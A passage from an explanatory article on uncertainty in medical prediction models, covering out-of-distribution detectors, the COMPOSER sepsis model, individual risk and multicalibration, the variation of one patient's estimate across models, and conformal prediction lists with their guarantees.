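| Top probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Distance combined with output scores | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 88% |

Top probability was close to useless. At its 8% detection rate, the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example would produce 503 alarms, of which 8 would be correct. Averaging repeated runs with parts of the network switched off at random, which takes less computation than training several models, did no better. For the surgery classifier, top probability had an AUROC of 0.33 on images from entirely different procedures (cataract operations and bowel examinations). This is worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to be more confident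 about these images than about images of gallbladder surgery.

Gutbrod and colleagues traced one cause to the classifier's use of the label "grasper". When it gave an instrument that label, its average probability was 79% in familiar videos and 94% in the pig operations. The features of the unfamiliar instruments were mostly close to those of graspers, and the classifier seems to have labelled anything that didn't clearly belong to another class as a grasper.

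The best detector, in the bottom row, looks much stronger than the rest, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may mislead. It combines distances from every layer of the network, and it needs examples of unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight. The researchers took some of these examples from the same collections they later used for testing, whereas a hospital can't collect examples of images it doesn't anticipate. The early layers also respond to edges, colours and other basic properties that vary with the scanner and the stain. The detector separated tumour slides almost perfectly when the scanner, hospital and species all differed, but it did considerably worse on slides of a different tumour from the same scanner and hospital. It could therefore miss a rare ovarian tumour scanned on the hospital's usual machine.

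Rankings on ordinary photographs are a poor guide to choosing a detector for medical images, and the top-ranked detector may be one of the weaker options. Detectors based on a classifier's probabilities do comparatively well on photographs, but those based on features do better on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suspect that this is because medical images vary less, though they haven't established it.

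There is much less evidence on patient records. In an early test in 2020, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà tried uncertainty methods on groups of patients who were not in the training data. Almost none of the methods detected those patients convincingly.

These results don't fully support some of the advice given to hospitals. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, recommends predictive entropy as one measure for catching unfamiliar cases. Entropy describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. When there are only two possible answers, entropy ranks patients in the same order as top probability, so it misses the same unfamiliar cases. Kelly also wants evidence that a model's uncertainty rises when its inputs shift, and a hospital that uses entropy should insist on that evidence.

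### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Li and colleagues think that better detectors of these kinds won't solve the problem. A distance detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a confidence detector measures whether the model gives similar probabilities to several of its known answers. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it did depend on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) ÷ p(x | familiar). The denominator can be estimated from the training data, but the numerator requires someone to specify what unfamiliar inputs look like. Detectors are needed because nobody can specify that in advance.

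Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable in general. If unfamiliar inputs can be anything, including things that closely resemble familiar ones, no training procedure is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector. Detection is learnable under narrower conditions. A hospital that wants to catch CT scans sent to an MRI classifier can expect to succeed because the problem is well defined, unlike the problem of catching "anything odd".

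Even a perfect detector would only partly meet the doctor's need, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar patient and wrong about a familiar one. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs and 555 alarms, if the model is right for 90% of familiar inputs, flagged or not, and 70% of unfamiliar ones, it makes about 1,020 errors. About 67 of these are on flagged inputs, and about 950 come without an alarm. Of the flagged outputs, 88% are correct. Most errors occur on familiar inputs because there are so many more of them. A wrong output for the 58-year-old woman whose mother and sister had ovarian cancer would be one of these errors, since every value the model receives about her is ordinary.

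In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two image classifiers on X-rays from the NIH and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. A detector that recognised hospitals outside the training data would have flagged every X-ray from Hanoi. Yet one classifier's AUROC for the findings it looked for was 0.89 there, compared with 0.83 at the NIH. This may be because panels of five radiologists labelled the Hanoi images, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. At Stanford, the same classifier still ranked X-rays with fluid in the lung tissue above others fairly well. But with the threshold carried over from the NIH, its sensitivity for this finding fell from 42% to under 1%. The remedy was a new threshold for the whole hospital, which nobody would have inferred from an alarm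 about a single X-ray.

Chapagai and colleagues also looked for a direct signal of error. Between 47% and 66% of the classifiers' findings were wrong, depending on the classifier and hospital. The most reliable signal was the classifier's confidence, measured as the gap between its output and the threshold. It separated correct from wrong findings with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of one classifier's findings cut the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each finding added almost nothing. They also cite two benchmarks in which no confidence score consistently outperformed simple baselines. One is a large 2026 evaluation of biomedical images by Steinmetz and colleagues.

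So confidence was nearly useless for detecting unfamiliar medical images, but it is the best available signal of error, if a modest one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also separates the two tasks and notes that distance scores are better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs than mistakes. A hospital therefore has to decide whether it wants to catch unfamiliar inputs or mistakes before it chooses a detector. Trying to do both with one model can backfire. Li and colleagues trained a photograph classifier to be uncertain about a set of foreign images. It became better at detecting most kinds of foreign image, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones fell by more than 10%. This is a bad trade-off for medicine, because hospitals would mostly prefer a model that stays accurate on images from another scanner to one that only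 flags them as unfamiliar.

### COMPOSER, a sepsis model that rejects unfamiliar patients

COMPOSER, developed at the University of California San Diego, predicts sepsis from patient records and has a built-in detector for records unlike its training data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*. Every hour the model takes in 40 variables, such as heart rate, blood results and age, along with recent trends. Older results count for less. At the start of training, a new result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a two-day-old result 0.24. The network then condenses the record into 40 numbers.

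COMPOSER compares these 40 numbers with two stored collections of condensed records, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. For each collection, it calculates the share of stored records that are at least as unusual as the new one. This step uses conformal prediction, a family of methods that evaluate a new case by its rank among stored cases. If the share is above 5% for either collection, the model gives a risk estimate; otherwise, it labels the patient "indeterminate" for that hour.

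For instance, suppose each collection holds 1,000 records. If 30 of the sepsis records and 200 of the others are at least as unusual as a new patient's record, the shares are 3% and 20%, and she gets an estimate. If the counts are 30 and 40, the shares are 3% and 4%, and she gets no estimate.

The developers chose which training records to include in the collections by setting limits on missing values and on the model's errors. They used the limits that gave the best predictions, with extra weight on not missing sepsis. A rejected patient is therefore unlike the reasonably complete records on which the model did well. This partly answers the objection that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily produce a wrong output, because the comparison records were selected partly for the model's accuracy on them.

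Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on the records of 515,720 patients in the intensive care units and emergency departments of two American academic centres. Its AUROC was between 0.925 and 0.953. It rejected about 20% of the hourly records from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with sepsis. Typically, it rejected every relevant hour for around 1% of patients with sepsis, so few of them went without any prediction.

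In the second centre's intensive care units, a plain neural network with the same inputs raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, and COMPOSER raised 0.043. In a 20-bed unit, that is about six an hour compared with just under one. Shashikumar and colleagues credit the rejection step, but the plain network also lacked the weighting of older results, so the comparison doesn't show how much that step contributed. The share of alarms that were correct was nearly the same for both models, 23.0% and 24.3%. If false alarms fell by 85% and that share hardly changed, correct alarms must have fallen steeply too, which doesn't fit with COMPOSER catching 79% of the sepsis hours. The two measures probably use different ways of counting alarms.

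The university then put COMPOSER into its two emergency departments. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the December 2022 launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. When the predicted risk crossed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for it. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. In over half of cases, nurses chose the reply saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

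Before COMPOSER's launch, 10.3% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, and afterwards 9.5% did. The study reports a larger benefit, 1.9 percentage points, because it compares the 9.5% with a forecast that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, with a plausible range of 9.8% to 13.0%. The forecast came from a statistical model fitted to the earlier months and adjusted for season, age, severity of illness and other factors. The 1.9-point benefit corresponds to 22 more patients surviving, and the raw fall of 0.8 points to about nine. Sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter, so it is reasonable for the forecast to rise then, but more than half of the reported benefit depends on the forecast.

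The share of patients who received the full recommended sepsis treatment also rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, a change that could save lives. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves poorer patients.

A before-and-after study can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Boussina and colleagues knew of no other improvement project in those months, but they had no department without COMPOSER to compare with, and staff may have become more alert to sepsis because of the launch. They also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken blood cultures and given several days of antibiotics. If the alerts led doctors to do this for milder cases, the death rate would fall even if no one was saved. The departments recorded 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Winter could explain the increase, and the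 patients' average severity did not change, so the inclusion of milder cases is only a possibility. The study also did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

Both departments used the complete model, so the study cannot show whether rejecting unfamiliar patients contributed anything. To measure its effect, a hospital would have to run COMPOSER with and without the rejection step over the same months. It is also unclear what a nurse should do about an indeterminate patient. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separating the reasons, so that a record with too many gaps might prompt a request for more blood tests. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that keeps the rejection step and uses a language model to check for other diagnoses when the risk estimate falls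 in an uncertain range.

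## Estimating how accurate the output is for one patient

Suppose the 58-year-old woman's measurements are ordinary, her scan came from a familiar machine, and no detector flagged her record. Her doctor still has to decide how much weight to give the estimated risk of 0.14. The doctor could check a blood pressure reading by repeating it with a better instrument, but no instrument measures risk, and the outcome of surgery will not show whether the estimate was right.

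### One patient, many groups

The doctor can only compare the estimate with what happened to other patients, and somebody has to choose which ones. These invented figures could all be true of the same woman:

| Women counted as similar to her | Share with cancer |
|---|---|
| All women with an ovarian mass at her hospital | 20% |
| Those aged 55 to 60 | 26% |
| Those with her age, blood marker and scan measurements | 14% |
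| Those who also have a mother and sister with ovarian cancer | 35% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The model gives her 0.14, the figure in the third row, because its developers chose those inputs. If they had left out the blood marker, the figure would be different, though her body would be the same. Stern (2012), in *Individual Risk*, argues that patients have no unique probability of an outcome, except in diseases that follow simple rules of inheritance. Adding risk factors to a model changes the figure but doesn't make it the patient's unique probability.

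Narrowing the group can make the estimate less certain because fewer patients are left in it. The third row might come from several hundred women and the fourth from six, which would make the fourth figure much less certain. The narrowest possible group contains only the patient herself, so its cancer rate can only be 0 or 100%.

Sometimes neither group is narrower than the other. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) describes a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails exams in general, or the rate at which students in general fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ. A doctor faces the same difficulty when a woman who has had three benign ovarian masses develops another. The doctor could get different estimates of the risk that the new mass is malignant by using her own history or the outcomes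 of other women with similar masses.

People easily mistake a group's figure for their own. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, and added that the risk differs for each woman. Dawid thinks the number came from the website of a genetic testing company, which listed risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

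### Whether an individual risk exists

Dekkers and Mulder (2020), in *When will individuals meet their personalized probabilities?*, argue that nobody will ever predict perfectly whether a given person gets a disease. Some of their arguments concern practical limits or limits on what anyone can know. Others question whether individual risks, in the sense that such prediction requires, exist at all. Ahlbom (2020), in *Epidemiology is about disease in populations*, finds the case convincing.

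Dawid's survey of what "probability" can mean shows why the doubt is hard to dismiss. The number might be a physical tendency of the patient's body, as arsenic has a tendency to kill, but the only way to measure such a tendency in one person is to count what happens in a group. It is also unclear whether bodies have such tendencies. *Future-oriented chance prioritarianism* points out that a heart attack driven by cholesterol may result from a fixed chain of causes, with no chance involved. The ovarian mass is an even clearer case, because it is already malignant or benign.

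Alternatively, the probability might be a degree of belief, which Dawid explains as the odds at which someone would bet. It then depends on who is betting and what that person knows. The model, the doctor and the woman's sister could give three different probabilities without any of them being mistaken. Dawid also reasons in the reverse direction, assuming that individual risks exist and working out what they would imply for groups. He arrives at essentially unique values for those risks, but they are relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them.

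These arguments are strong reasons to doubt the promise of a perfectly personal prediction. *Time to reality check the promises of machine learning-powered precision medicine* (Wilkinson, Arnold and colleagues, 2020) compares the problem to rolling dice. Knowing that seven is the most likely total of two dice does not let anyone predict the next roll, and more data about the dice won't help.

They are much weaker objections to using 0.14 to make a decision. A threshold of 0.10 implies that the hospital considers one missed cancer as bad as nine unnecessary referrals, because at that risk there are nine women without cancer for each woman with it. If 1,000 women all have an estimate of 0.14 and it is well calibrated, referring all of them causes 860 unnecessary referrals. Referring none of them misses 140 cancers, which on the hospital's scale is as bad as 1,260 unnecessary referrals. Referral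 is therefore the better policy for these women, and the calculation doesn't require a true risk for any one of them.

It did require the doctor to have no reason to treat any one of the women differently from the rest. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, and Dawid shows that when it holds, the frequency in the group is also the right probability for each member. Learning about the 58-year-old's mother and sister gives the doctor a reason to treat her differently from the other 999, so the condition no longer holds, even if the model's estimate for the group is perfect. Dawid concludes that individual risk remains a deeply problematic idea, but that people can make good practical use of it if they know the pitfalls.

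### Calibration inside smaller groups

Patients with the same well-calibrated estimate can have very different risks. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 women with an estimate of 0.14 have scans that show blood flow inside the solid area, a finding that the hospital records but the model does not use. Of these 500, 120 have cancer, a risk of 0.24. Of the other 500, 20 have cancer, a risk of 0.04. The total is 140 in 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.14. Yet half the women have a risk well below the referral threshold of 0.10 and are referred anyway.

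Using the blood flow would help. If the hospital referred only the 500 women at 0.24, it would make 380 unnecessary referrals and miss 20 cancers. Together these are equivalent to 560 unnecessary referrals, compared with 860 if it referred everyone.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a partial remedy. It requires a model to be calibrated within each of a long list of groups, which may overlap: women over 50, women with blood flow in the mass, women scanned at one clinic. For every group G on the list and every estimate v, the condition is

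|P(cancer | estimate = v, patient in G) − v| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance, say 0.02. A program searches for a group and an estimate that break the rule. It would find the women with blood flow at 0.14, whose observed risk is 0.24, and raise their estimates to match. Correcting one group can upset another that shares some of its members, so the program repeats the search until no gap exceeds the tolerance. The process does come to an end, because every correction reduces the average squared error on the data.

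This deals with part of the reference class problem. The doctor no longer has to choose between the patient's age group and her scan group, because the estimate has to be right on average for both groups. But the list can include only recorded characteristics, so it can't include her family history.

The other obstacle is having too few patients. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend checking calibration by subgroup but warn that the results will be imprecise unless the dataset is very large. Suppose a test includes 100 women over 50 with estimates near 0.14, and 14 of them have cancer. The true frequency for such women could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.22, a range that includes the threshold. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 combinations, which is more than the number of women in the ovarian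 model's original test. Multicalibration is feasible because it checks only the listed groups, not every combination, so a patient with an unusual combination can still get a poor estimate.

### What more data can and cannot settle

Aleatoric uncertainty here is about whether this woman is one of the 14% who have cancer. It remains because patients with the same recorded data have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is about the 0.14 itself, since a better-informed model might have given 0.06 or 0.25.

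*Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* (Rosenthal and Sabuncu, 2025) lists reasons why the accuracy of predictions has a limit, including random mutation and disagreement between the experts who label the training cases. Larger models and more data of the same kind can bring accuracy up to that limit but not past it. A new kind of measurement can raise the limit, as measuring blood flow did in the example by splitting one group at 0.14 into two. The amount of aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on what the hospital measures.

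In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. Estimation uncertainty arises because training on a different sample of patients from the same hospital would have produced a slightly different model. Model uncertainty comes from the developers' choices, such as whether to use a regression formula or a collection of decision trees. Applicability uncertainty concerns how well the training data match the place where the model is used. One source is differences in the data, since one hospital may record a mass by its diameter and another by its volume. The other is distribution shift between hospitals or over time.

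A published confidence interval normally covers only estimation uncertainty. Readers see only the final model, so they can't see the developers' other choices.

### An ovarian cancer experiment with 594 ways to build a model

Barreñada and colleagues measured how much those hidden choices matter, using the same decision the 58-year-old woman faces. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven, Belgium, 49 of whom had a malignant tumour, and estimated their risks with many models. Every model used the same six inputs: age, the size of the mass, the proportion that was solid, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether certain growths in the mass had blood flow.

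The study combined 33 modelling methods, six ways of defining measurements and handling missing values, and training data from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö, to make 594 scenarios. For each scenario and each training set size (400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients), it trained one model on each of 100 random samples of patients. Each test patient therefore had 59,400 risk estimates at each size.

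To measure the spread of one patient's estimates, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% and took the difference between the highest and lowest that remained. They also counted how often a model's estimate fell on the opposite side of the 0.10 threshold from the majority.

| What varied | Patients in training | Mean AUROC | Mean 95% range of one patient's risk | Models disagreeing with the majority |
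|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample only | 400 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| Sample only | 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Sample only | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| Everything | 400 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| Everything | 2,000 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 11% |
| Everything | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

More patients nearly eliminated the disagreement when the method and hospital were fixed, but 25 times as many patients made little difference when all the choices could vary. For one test patient, the estimates covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. Mean AUROC barely changed throughout, so a hospital comparing average scores would not have noticed the disagreement or how it changed.

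The training hospital had the largest effect on decisions. With 10,000 patients, changing only the hospital whose data trained a logistic regression (a standard formula for risks) made 8% of its recommendations differ from the majority, compared with 5% for changing the modelling method. Prevalence may explain part of this, since half of the tumours in the Rome data were malignant but under a quarter of those in Malmö were. A correction like the one for prevalence shift might make the models agree more.

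The larger training sets were synthetic. The researchers had only about 1,000 real patients from each hospital, so they fitted a program to those records and used it to generate 100,000 artificial ones per hospital. The artificial records matched the real ones well, except in the proportion of solid tissue. But 10,000 artificial patients contain no more real information than the 1,000 they were based on, so the bottom row is best read as a simulation. With 400 real patients, the range was again 0.46 and the disagreement 11%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the artificial records.

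The size of the spread depends on which models are included. At 10,000 patients, the AUROC of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so they did not all perform equally well. Some methods split every measurement into "high" and "low" at the median, which statisticians advise against. One method filled in missing CA125 values with the typical value among women with the same outcome, which a hospital can't do for a new patient because it doesn't yet know the outcome. Barreñada and colleagues believe that, on balance, they underestimated the uncertainty, because they always used the same six inputs and had few options for varying the data. Even when they left out the tree-based models and changed only the regression method, the average range was 0.11.

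They think hospitals can still use such models, because usefulness for the population is enough to justify one. They scored each model by its relative utility, which is the share of the possible improvement over a simple policy that the model achieves. The simple policy here was to operate on everyone. Zero means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The median at 10,000 patients was 0.18, so a typical model did some good across the 100 patients, even though another equally useful model would have advised some of them differently. The argument is sound for the same reason that referring all the women at 0.14 was sound, but it requires evidence that the particular model is useful. Some of the 59,400 models had a relative utility far below zero, which means that patients would have done better without them.

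### Other diseases, and the effect of random numbers

*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement from a simpler design. The study used data from 6,087 patients with suspected blood clots in the leg, 1,146 of whom had one, to build five models by different methods from the same six inputs. The models' AUROCs ranged only from 0.81 to 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk was 0.03 from a model made of decision trees, 0.36 from a logistic regression and 0.37 from a neural network.

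All three figures are above 0.02, the threshold for this decision, so the patient's care would have been the same. For another patient, the estimates were 0.00, 0.011, 0.012, 0.028 and 0.10, so that patient's care would have depended on which model was used.

Some of this is ordinary miscalibration, which a hospital can detect. The tree-based model tended to overestimate risks, and one of the others tended to underestimate them. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the logistic regression and the neural network as well calibrated, and those two models gave nearly the same estimates for both patients. At the 0.02 threshold, however, the regression caught 98% of the clots and the network caught 82%. About 5% of the patients to whom the network assigned a risk below 0.02 had a clot. Its estimates were too low in the range where the decision is made, and a calibration plot covering every risk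 from 0 to 1 can easily hide that.

Models trained with the same method on the same data can still disagree, like the copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained with different random numbers. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) set out to compare the effect of changing the random seed, which determines those numbers, with the effect of drawing a new sample of patients.

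They retrained each model 100 times, either on fresh samples or on the same sample with new seeds, and measured the 95% range of every test patient's risk. They conclude that for large networks the two effects are comparable in size. Their own results support this only loosely. These are the ranges for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5:

| Model | Patients in training | New samples | New seeds only |
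|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 |
| Larger neural network | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 |
| Logistic regression, randomised fitting | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 |

With 500 patients, changing the seed produced little more than a quarter of the spread that new samples did, and with 5,000 it produced about three-fifths. The two spreads were closest for a logistic regression with only six adjustable numbers, fitted by a procedure that uses random steps. The same kind of model did not vary with the seed when fitted in the standard way, so the fitting procedure matters as well as the size of the model. Developers can remove much of the variation by averaging several copies.

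More practically, Miller and Blume found that a wide range of estimates for one patient need not change the decision. On real data from heart attack patients, their network's estimates varied most for those at high risk of dying. The decision threshold was about 0.07, so most of these patients stayed above it despite the variation.

### Measuring the spread for one patient

Developers can measure estimation uncertainty for a single patient by bootstrapping. They draw a new training set at random from the original records, putting each record back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They then repeat the whole process of building the model and record the new estimate for the patient. After 100 or more rounds, they have a spread of estimates.

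Suppose they do this 100 times for the 58-year-old woman, and 21 of the refitted models put her below 0.10. Barreñada and colleagues would give her a decision uncertainty of 0.21, the share of models on the minority side of the threshold. The highest possible value is 0.5. Miller and Blume instead count pairs of models that fall on opposite sides of the threshold. There are 21 × 79 = 1,659 such pairs out of 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950, so her flip rate is 0.34. This estimates the chance that two hospitals would give her different advice if each trained its own version on a fresh sample.

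Thomassen and colleagues devised a measure that may be easier to picture, the effective sample size. If the doctor could find n women exactly like this one and simply count the cancers among them, the standard error of the resulting risk (its typical distance from the truth) would be the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n. Turning the formula round gives

n = p(1 − p) ÷ (standard error)²

For her, p(1 − p) is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.12. If the refitted models' estimates have a standard error of 0.05, then n is 0.12 ÷ 0.0025, or about 48, so the model's estimate is about as precise as one based on 48 women just like her. With a standard error of 0.11, n falls to about 10, which Barreñada and colleagues mention as a possible minimum for showing an estimate at all.

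A model trained on many patients can still have a small effective sample size for an individual patient. Thomassen and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 23,034 American heart attack patients, and all had an AUROC of 0.82 or 0.83 on patients elsewhere. The median effective sample size was 2,532 for logistic regression, 193 for a neural network and 4 for a model made of many decision trees. Even with logistic regression, one patient's estimate was only as precise as an estimate from 12 similar patients. People with rare combinations of characteristics tend to have low effective sample sizes, so the measure can also show which groups the training data represent poorly.

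All these calculations can understate the uncertainty because they usually vary only the sample. Suppose the average ranges from the ovarian experiment at 10,000 patients roughly apply to this patient. The sampling range of 0.04 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.01 and an effective sample of over 1,000 women. The range of 0.39 from all sources of variation corresponds to a standard error of about 0.10 and an effective sample of 12 women. A doctor who saw only the sampling figure would greatly overestimate how much evidence supports the 0.14.

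### Showing the interval to patients

Some tools already report an interval. Riley and colleagues cite CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old patient, it estimates a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The whole interval indicates a high risk, so it supports the estimate. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, a doctor could reasonably ask whether the model was useful for this patient.

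The interval describes uncertainty about a risk, not about the outcome, and specialists have confused the two as well. Dawid criticises researchers who tried to calculate an interval for a single event, using a card game that the player wins 75% of the time. For one deal, they gave a 95% interval of 12% to 99%. But the player will either win or lose that deal, and the chance of winning is exactly 75%, so the interval doesn't describe anything.

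Riley and colleagues want developers to calculate the uncertainty of every estimate, so that hospitals and regulators can see it. There is less agreement about whether doctors should tell patients. Members of patient groups generally told the researchers that they would want to know. A representative of people affected by Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a patient a 70% chance of survival, and now wonders how reliable that figure was. Knowing the interval might have changed the choice of treatment. The representative called telling patients about this uncertainty "ethically mandatory", but accepted that some families would rather not hear it, particularly where only one treatment exists.

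The argument against showing patients an interval is that one probability is already hard to take in. A patient who hears that 30 in 100 people like him will die within five years has to live with not knowing whether he is one of the 30. Adding that the 30 might be 20 or 40 may only confuse or frighten him. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution for this reason. Riley and colleagues accept the point and do not recommend showing intervals by default.

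An interval often leaves the immediate decision unchanged. If the 58-year-old's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.24, the best single estimate is still 0.14, and the hospital's rule is still to refer her. Because of the interval, the doctor might look for more evidence first, such as by ordering a second scan or asking about her family. Occasionally, calculating the interval also changes the estimate. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The model's formula gives 0.051, but the average over the refitted models is 0.047, so he would not choose a biopsy based on the average. Both figures are so close to the threshold that neither choice is clearly better.

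The same interval can matter to one patient and not to another. Riley and colleagues imagine two men, each with an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.005 and an interval from 0.001 to 0.10. An 85-year-old with several other illnesses might see no reason for a biopsy even if his risk were 0.10. A healthy 40-year-old could lose decades of life if his risk were that high, so he might well ask for another test.

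## Returning several answers or passing the case to a clinician

A doctor given an interval around 0.14 still has to work out what it means for the diagnosis. A system can instead list every diagnosis it can't reasonably rule out, or withhold its answer and pass the case to a clinician. Developers usually build such lists with conformal prediction, the method COMPOSER used to reject unfamiliar records. Its mathematical guarantee covers less than people often assume.

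### Building the list

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, needs a trained model and a calibration set, which is a separate group of past patients with known diagnoses. Suppose the hospital's calibration set for its ovarian model contains 19 women, and the hospital accepts an error rate of 10%.

1. Run the model on each woman and subtract the probability it gives her true diagnosis from 1. The result is her score. A woman with cancer scores 0.88 if the model gave cancer a probability of 0.12.
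2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration patients. Here that is 20 × 0.9, or 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.88.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that would score 0.88 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.12.

The 58-year-old woman's probabilities are 0.14 for malignant and 0.86 for benign, so her list contains both. For a woman with a 0.05 probability of malignancy, the list contains only "benign".

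This works because a new woman's score, when ranked with the other 19, is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, provided nothing sets her apart from those patients. Her true diagnosis is missing from the list only if her score comes 19th or 20th, which happens 10% of the time. This holds however good the model is, but a poor model produces higher scores, which raise the cut-off and make the lists longer. With fewer than nine calibration patients, the position calculated in step 2 is beyond the end of the row, so every list has to contain every diagnosis.

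The same steps work when the model predicts a measured quantity, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. The score is then the size of the model's error. If a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, and the 18th smallest past error was 5 points, the patient's interval runs from 7 to 17 points.

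The list doesn't help the 58-year-old much. Her doctor knew before running the model that the mass was either benign or malignant, and the risk estimate of 0.14 is more informative than that. The list can also conflict with the hospital's referral rule. A woman with a risk of 0.11 gets "benign" alone, but the hospital refers everyone at 0.10 or above. The list's cut-off of 0.12 is based on an overall error rate, which counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, while the referral threshold counts a missed cancer as nine times worse. Lists are more useful when there are many possible diagnoses and the doctor wants to know which to investigate.

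### What the guarantee covers

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, states the guarantee as

P(true diagnosis is on the list) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the chosen error rate. It holds if the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients. The probability is an average over all the patients who might arrive. It is not the probability that one particular list is right.

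A list that contains both "benign" and "malignant" can't be wrong, so all the errors are in the other lists. Suppose 400 of 1,000 women get both diagnoses and 600 get one, and the overall error rate is 10%. All 100 errors are among the 600, so one in six of the single diagnoses is wrong. A doctor who sees "benign" alone and assumes it is 90% likely to be right would be too confident. A program could also meet the 90% guarantee without using any information about the patient, by listing both diagnoses nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time.

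The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the result for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of nine types of colon tissue and a target of 90%. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations produced lists that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, the problem disappeared. By Vovk's formula, the hospital in the ovarian example, which calibrated on 19 women, has about a 20% chance that its lists will contain the right answer less than 85% of the time.

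Averaging over diagnoses can hide something worse. Suppose a cancer centre tests its lists on 1,000 women:

| True diagnosis | Women | True diagnosis on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 630 | 610 | 97% |
| Malignant | 370 | 290 | 78% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The guarantee holds, but the lists for 80 women with cancer leave cancer out. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a milder version of this problem in a test on chest X-rays. With standard conformal prediction, the lists included the correct answer in 90.0% of cases overall, but in 84.2% of cases in one of the two classes and 92.0% in the other.

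### Calibrating each group separately

Vovk's remedy is to calibrate each diagnosis separately, using only patients who have it. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 0.93 among 19 women with cancer and 0.30 among 19 women with benign masses. The hospital then lists "malignant" when its probability is at least 0.07 and "benign" when its probability is at least 0.70. Women whose predicted risk of cancer is between 0.07 and 0.30 get both diagnoses. On average, at least 90% of women with cancer will have "malignant" on their lists. With only two diagnoses, this method comes close to choosing one ordinary threshold for its sensitivity and another for its specificity.

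The hospital could also choose a 5% error rate for cancers and 20% for benign masses, or calibrate separately for each age group or scanner. Each group then needs enough patients of its own. If a fifth of the women have cancer, the hospital needs about 95 women to get 19 cancer cases, and about 1,000 to get 200.

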